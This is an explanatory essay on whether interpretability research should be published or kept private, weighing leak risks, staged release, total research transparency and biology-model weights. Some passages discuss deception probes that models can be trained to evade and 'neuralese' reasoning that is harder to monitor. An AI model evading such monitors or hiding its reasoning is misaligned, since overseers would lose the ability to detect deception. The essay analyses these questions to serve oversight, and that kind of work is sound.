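Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. His argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) has roughly four steps:

1. Making advanced AI safe through interpretability would require a much deeper understanding of neural networks.
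2. Researchers would come across serious capability improvements before they understood enough to make AI safe.
3. If they published at that stage, other people would use the improvements.
4. They should therefore start working privately before then.

Soares wanted researchers from different organisations to form a network, share findings freely within it, and commit not to use them to advance the most capable AI. He conceded that secrecy hinders research and that the field was probably not yet close to dangerous insights. He also thought it far more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

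The commitment about use is essential because the labs that do much of the interpretability research also build the most capable models. Without it, withholding a finding would be ordinary commercial secrecy, since the lab can still use the finding to improve its own models while everyone else loses the safety benefit. In the 2023 debate, Oliver Habryka pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities.

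Researchers would also have to stop publishing before they made a dangerous discovery, without knowing how close they were. Anthropic's paper on induction heads appeared in March 2022, and H3, an architecture it helped inspire, followed that December. The insight had therefore been public for nine months before anyone could cite H3 as a warning.

### Would secrecy work?

Critics of secrecy say it would slow safety research more than capabilities research. One commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability tools to early cars and to PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, arguing that such things improve because many people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner within five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. If each lost month of preparation raises the hazard by 3%,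 as in the earlier invented example, the tools would have to cut the hazard by about 16% to offset six lost months. A widely used set of tools might do that, but a single paper almost certainly wouldn't.

Soares's critics are right if progress comes mostly from improving tools. If it comes from a few deep insights, a small group would lose much less by keeping them private. Interpretability has needed both so far. The idea of superposition came from a few people, but making autoencoders work on large models took several labs and a lot of shared practical advice.

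Another objection is that large labs will rediscover anything important. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, agree that publishing a finding does less harm if the people who would misuse it could easily make it themselves. But they reject the excuse that another research group will publish it soon anyway. They tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Ten labs might each publish a dangerous method because they expect the other nine to do so, even if all ten would prefer that nobody did. Counterfactual contribution still correctly measures what a paper changed, but if everyone uses it to decide whether to publish, it can be a bad rule.

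Less capable groups also read what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. A deep insight helps strong research groups that had not quite reached it, code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. So even if OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have rediscovered a finding on their own, publishing it could still help a start-up or a university.

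The third objection is that trusted networks leak. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, a network of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one leak:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 100 members, the chance of a leak is 63%. A small network keeps secrets better but excludes more people, including students and independent researchers whom no member knows yet. One participant in the 2023 debate recommended sharing within a "local cluster". Another asked how this would work across organisations and whether anyone had tried it, and the first replied that he mostly meant staying within one research group.

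Labs have since tried to exchange evidence about risk privately, but Ajeya Cotra reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this proved "very difficult in practice". Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that investigates whether AI systems could escape human control. She says legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications.

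### When publishing helps defenders

The case for full disclosure often relies on experience with software security. A company that learns of a flaw in its program can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Publishing the flaw after that does little harm and helps other programmers avoid it.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this experience may not apply elsewhere. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The flaw had no cheap remedy, because owners would have had to replace their lock systems one by one. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. And in the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs but not shelters.

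Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would help misuse more than it would help prevent it. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary habits, which are harder to change than software is to patch. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise each other. But the conclusion covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so it doesn't settle whether to publish.

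The main worry with interpretability is careless use of a finding by a lab trying to get ahead, rather than misuse by a criminal. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that similar questions apply to careless users. The equivalent of a software patch would be a safeguard based on the same finding. Users often get patches automatically, but a lab has to choose to install a safeguard and may have to accept a slower product.

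### Options between release and secrecy

A lab can also choose how much to release, when, and to whom.

| Option | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages during 2019 | Gives people time to prepare | Two master's students published their own version |
| Private circulation | Researchers send a draft to a few colleagues | Brings early criticism from people likely to use the work for safety | Excludes newcomers and may leak |
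| Results without code | DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper | Slows groups that cannot rebuild a program from a description | Skilled competitors rebuilt it within months |
| Access on request | The makers of Grover, a generator of fake news, first gave its largest version only to researchers who emailed them | Lets the owner refuse people and keep a record | Recipients can pass on copies |
| Evidence of risk without the full method | METR's report on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident | Lets the public judge the danger | Others cannot repeat the investigation exactly |

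Delaying publication works well in software security because the company can patch the flaw in the meantime. A lab with a finding that could improve capabilities has no such patch to write, and if it only waits six months, the safety benefits also arrive six months late. It could use the time to build a safeguard from the finding and publish both together. Similarly, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers prepare defensive tools and release them more widely than the rest of their work.

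Private circulation can also be the first stage of a wider release. The 2023 post listed four stages in order of audience size: a few trusted colleagues, a safety forum, a public preprint and a major conference. It estimated that most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small community, and the first two stages would reach most of that community. But authors can't fully control the size of their audience. Neel Nanda's work on how networks suddenly learn to generalise reached many academics after his Twitter posts about it went viral.

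Cotra cares most about publishing evidence of risk. She argues that companies can't agree on safety standards until they know how dangerous current models are, what each company does about the danger, and whether those measures work. Public evidence also lets independent scientists contribute, and shows which outside evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they investigate. METR described how it investigated the Hugging Face incident but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks careful readers can still interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

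She wants companies to describe their safety practices in enough detail for competitors to reproduce and test them, which current reports seldom do. She doesn't recommend withholding methods in general. A lab that published only alarming results would make people aware of a problem without helping them fix it. A lab could reasonably publish the evidence and the safeguard but leave out whatever would mainly help someone build a stronger model. For many interpretability findings, though, nobody can separate that material from the rest.

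### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed making nearly all frontier research public. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate AI development and could check each other's compliance.

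Under total research transparency, the public could see almost everything that AI researchers see, including algorithms, code and the results of experiments. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models. The models' weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, along with customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to steal. At that rate, copying ten terabytes would take almost four months, even if the thief used the whole connection.

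The AI Futures Project hopes that making all research public would reduce racing as well as expose dangerous practices. Its example is models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. A lab might develop this method to gain an advantage, although it would make the model harder to monitor. If the research were public, competitors could copy the method immediately, so the lab would gain little. Readers of the plan objected that the first lab to use the method would still have some advantage.

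The biggest cost is that secret projects could use the published algorithms. The AI Futures Project compared three arrangements and made a very rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure area but can go home, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
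| Researchers cannot leave the secure area or send information out | 14% |

If these guesses are roughly right, almost half of the secrets in a secure building would still leak if the people working there could go home. An informal network that relied on promises would probably leak more. The AI Futures Project therefore relies mainly on preventing new algorithmic advances rather than hiding them. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, named buying time as the plan's first principle and total research transparency as its second. A single lab that published everything today would help its competitors without the slowdown that is supposed to make such transparency safe.

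Transparency could also discourage useful research, because a company that could not hide embarrassing results might avoid tests that could reveal them. Readers also objected that new algorithms could make existing open-weight models more dangerous, and that no government could reverse this by ending the policy.

Ajeya Cotra likes the idea but doubts it will happen. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she draws on METR's experience preparing a report on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance that each question was relevant to the risk of misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information, and when more people saw it, they raised many new considerations. A friend of Cotra's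 compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

With total transparency, outside scientists could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and competitors could spot violations. But Cotra calls this "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, some working inside the companies, though she thinks it would provide weaker grounds for trust.

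Cotra's account is good evidence that evaluators lack information they need under the current system, but weaker evidence that this information should be public. Auditors with full access and the right to publish their findings on risk could solve many of the problems she describes without revealing every algorithm to competitors. But they would be a small group and might miss something a larger one would catch.

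### Three cases

The best way to release a research result depends on the kind of result. The table uses the same questions to compare a probe that detects deception, an explanation that suggests a better architecture, and the weights of a powerful biology model.

| Question | Deception probe | Explanation of a network | Biology model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could produce it anyway? | Most labs with an interpretability team | Perhaps a few strong research groups | Groups that can afford the training |
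| Who gains most from its release? | Labs and auditors without a good probe | Groups that had almost found it | People with some skill but little money |
| What could go wrong? | Developers train models to evade it | Competitors build stronger models sooner | Someone designs a toxin or virus |
| Can others respond? | Yes, by building new probes | Only by speeding up safety work | Sometimes, but a vaccine may take years |

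**The probe.** Participants in the 2023 debate thought that detection methods such as probes carried relatively little risk, and publishing them has a clear benefit, because a headline accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 answers it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999:

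95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Only about one warning in eleven would be real. Outsiders can work this out only if the lab publishes both error rates, and they may also find kinds of deception that the probe misses.

Developers might train models until a deception probe stops firing, whether or not the deception has stopped. Similarly, when Grover's makers used a detector to filter out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as one reason not to make such a detector freely available. A lab could publish how it built a deception probe and how often the probe failed, but share some test examples and a few probes only with outside auditors. Even people who strongly favour openness could accept that.

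Suppose researchers explain how a network stores and combines features, and the explanation suggests an architecture that needs half as much computing power. The disagreement over publication is sharpest in cases like this. Potts wants interpretability researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, while Soares would want to keep many of the resulting findings private.

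Some people hope that improvements of this kind would make models easier to understand as well as more capable, which would be better than getting the same improvement by trial and error. But competitors could keep the efficient part of the design and change the rest until nobody understood the model. A lab should therefore test whether the safety benefit survives such changes before counting on it.

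Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, thought that if work is too risky to publish, researchers should often avoid doing it. Nanda made a similar point, but he also opposed secrecy because it would hold back a field that still had a lot to learn. Their advice helps researchers choose projects, but not decide what to do with an unexpected discovery. The lab that made the discovery could first share it with a few outside safety researchers, on condition that nobody, including the lab, uses it to build a stronger model during the review. Without that condition, the review would give the lab a head start.

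Releasing a biology model's weights is irreversible, as publishing an idea is, but it has more immediate practical consequences because anyone with a suitable computer can run the model. The owner can't monitor how people use it, and users can retrain it to remove safeguards. But biologists also benefit a lot from having the weights, partly because they can keep unpublished sequences on their own machines.

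In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. In a post for the company, Amodei, its CEO, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning open-weight models as a category. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting people against it would take years even in the best case.

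Amodei was writing about general AI models, and his argument doesn't apply equally to every specialised one. A program that predicts the shapes of known proteins is probably much less dangerous than one that designs working viruses. Amodei proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells closed models, but testing is still a better way to decide whether to release a model's weights than a general rule about biology. If a model gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous virus, its owner could keep the weights private and offer access through a website that checks users. If it doesn't, withholding the weights would mostly inconvenience scientists.

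### What the two sides still disagree about

Soares and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In 2023, both thought interpretability was important for safety, needed more researchers, and was not yet close to producing major capability gains. Nanda also expected that much better interpretability would help both safety and capabilities. They differed on whether researchers should prepare to keep their work secret or concentrate on getting good enough at interpretability for secrecy to matter.

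Which safety research to publish, and to whom, depends partly on whether large capability gains will come before large safety gains. Experience with weak methods can't settle this, but labs could keep dated records of whether each new finding improved capabilities or safety first. If the capability gains consistently came first, Soares's argument would be much stronger.

It is easier to test whether a trusted network could keep secrets. Organisers could give each member a slightly different version of a harmless but interesting result, then watch for copies outside the network. The differences would show whose copy had leaked. Organisers could also ask members whether the network had helped their safety research, and count how many qualified people it had turned away. Such a trial would be much more useful before anyone made a dangerous discovery than after.
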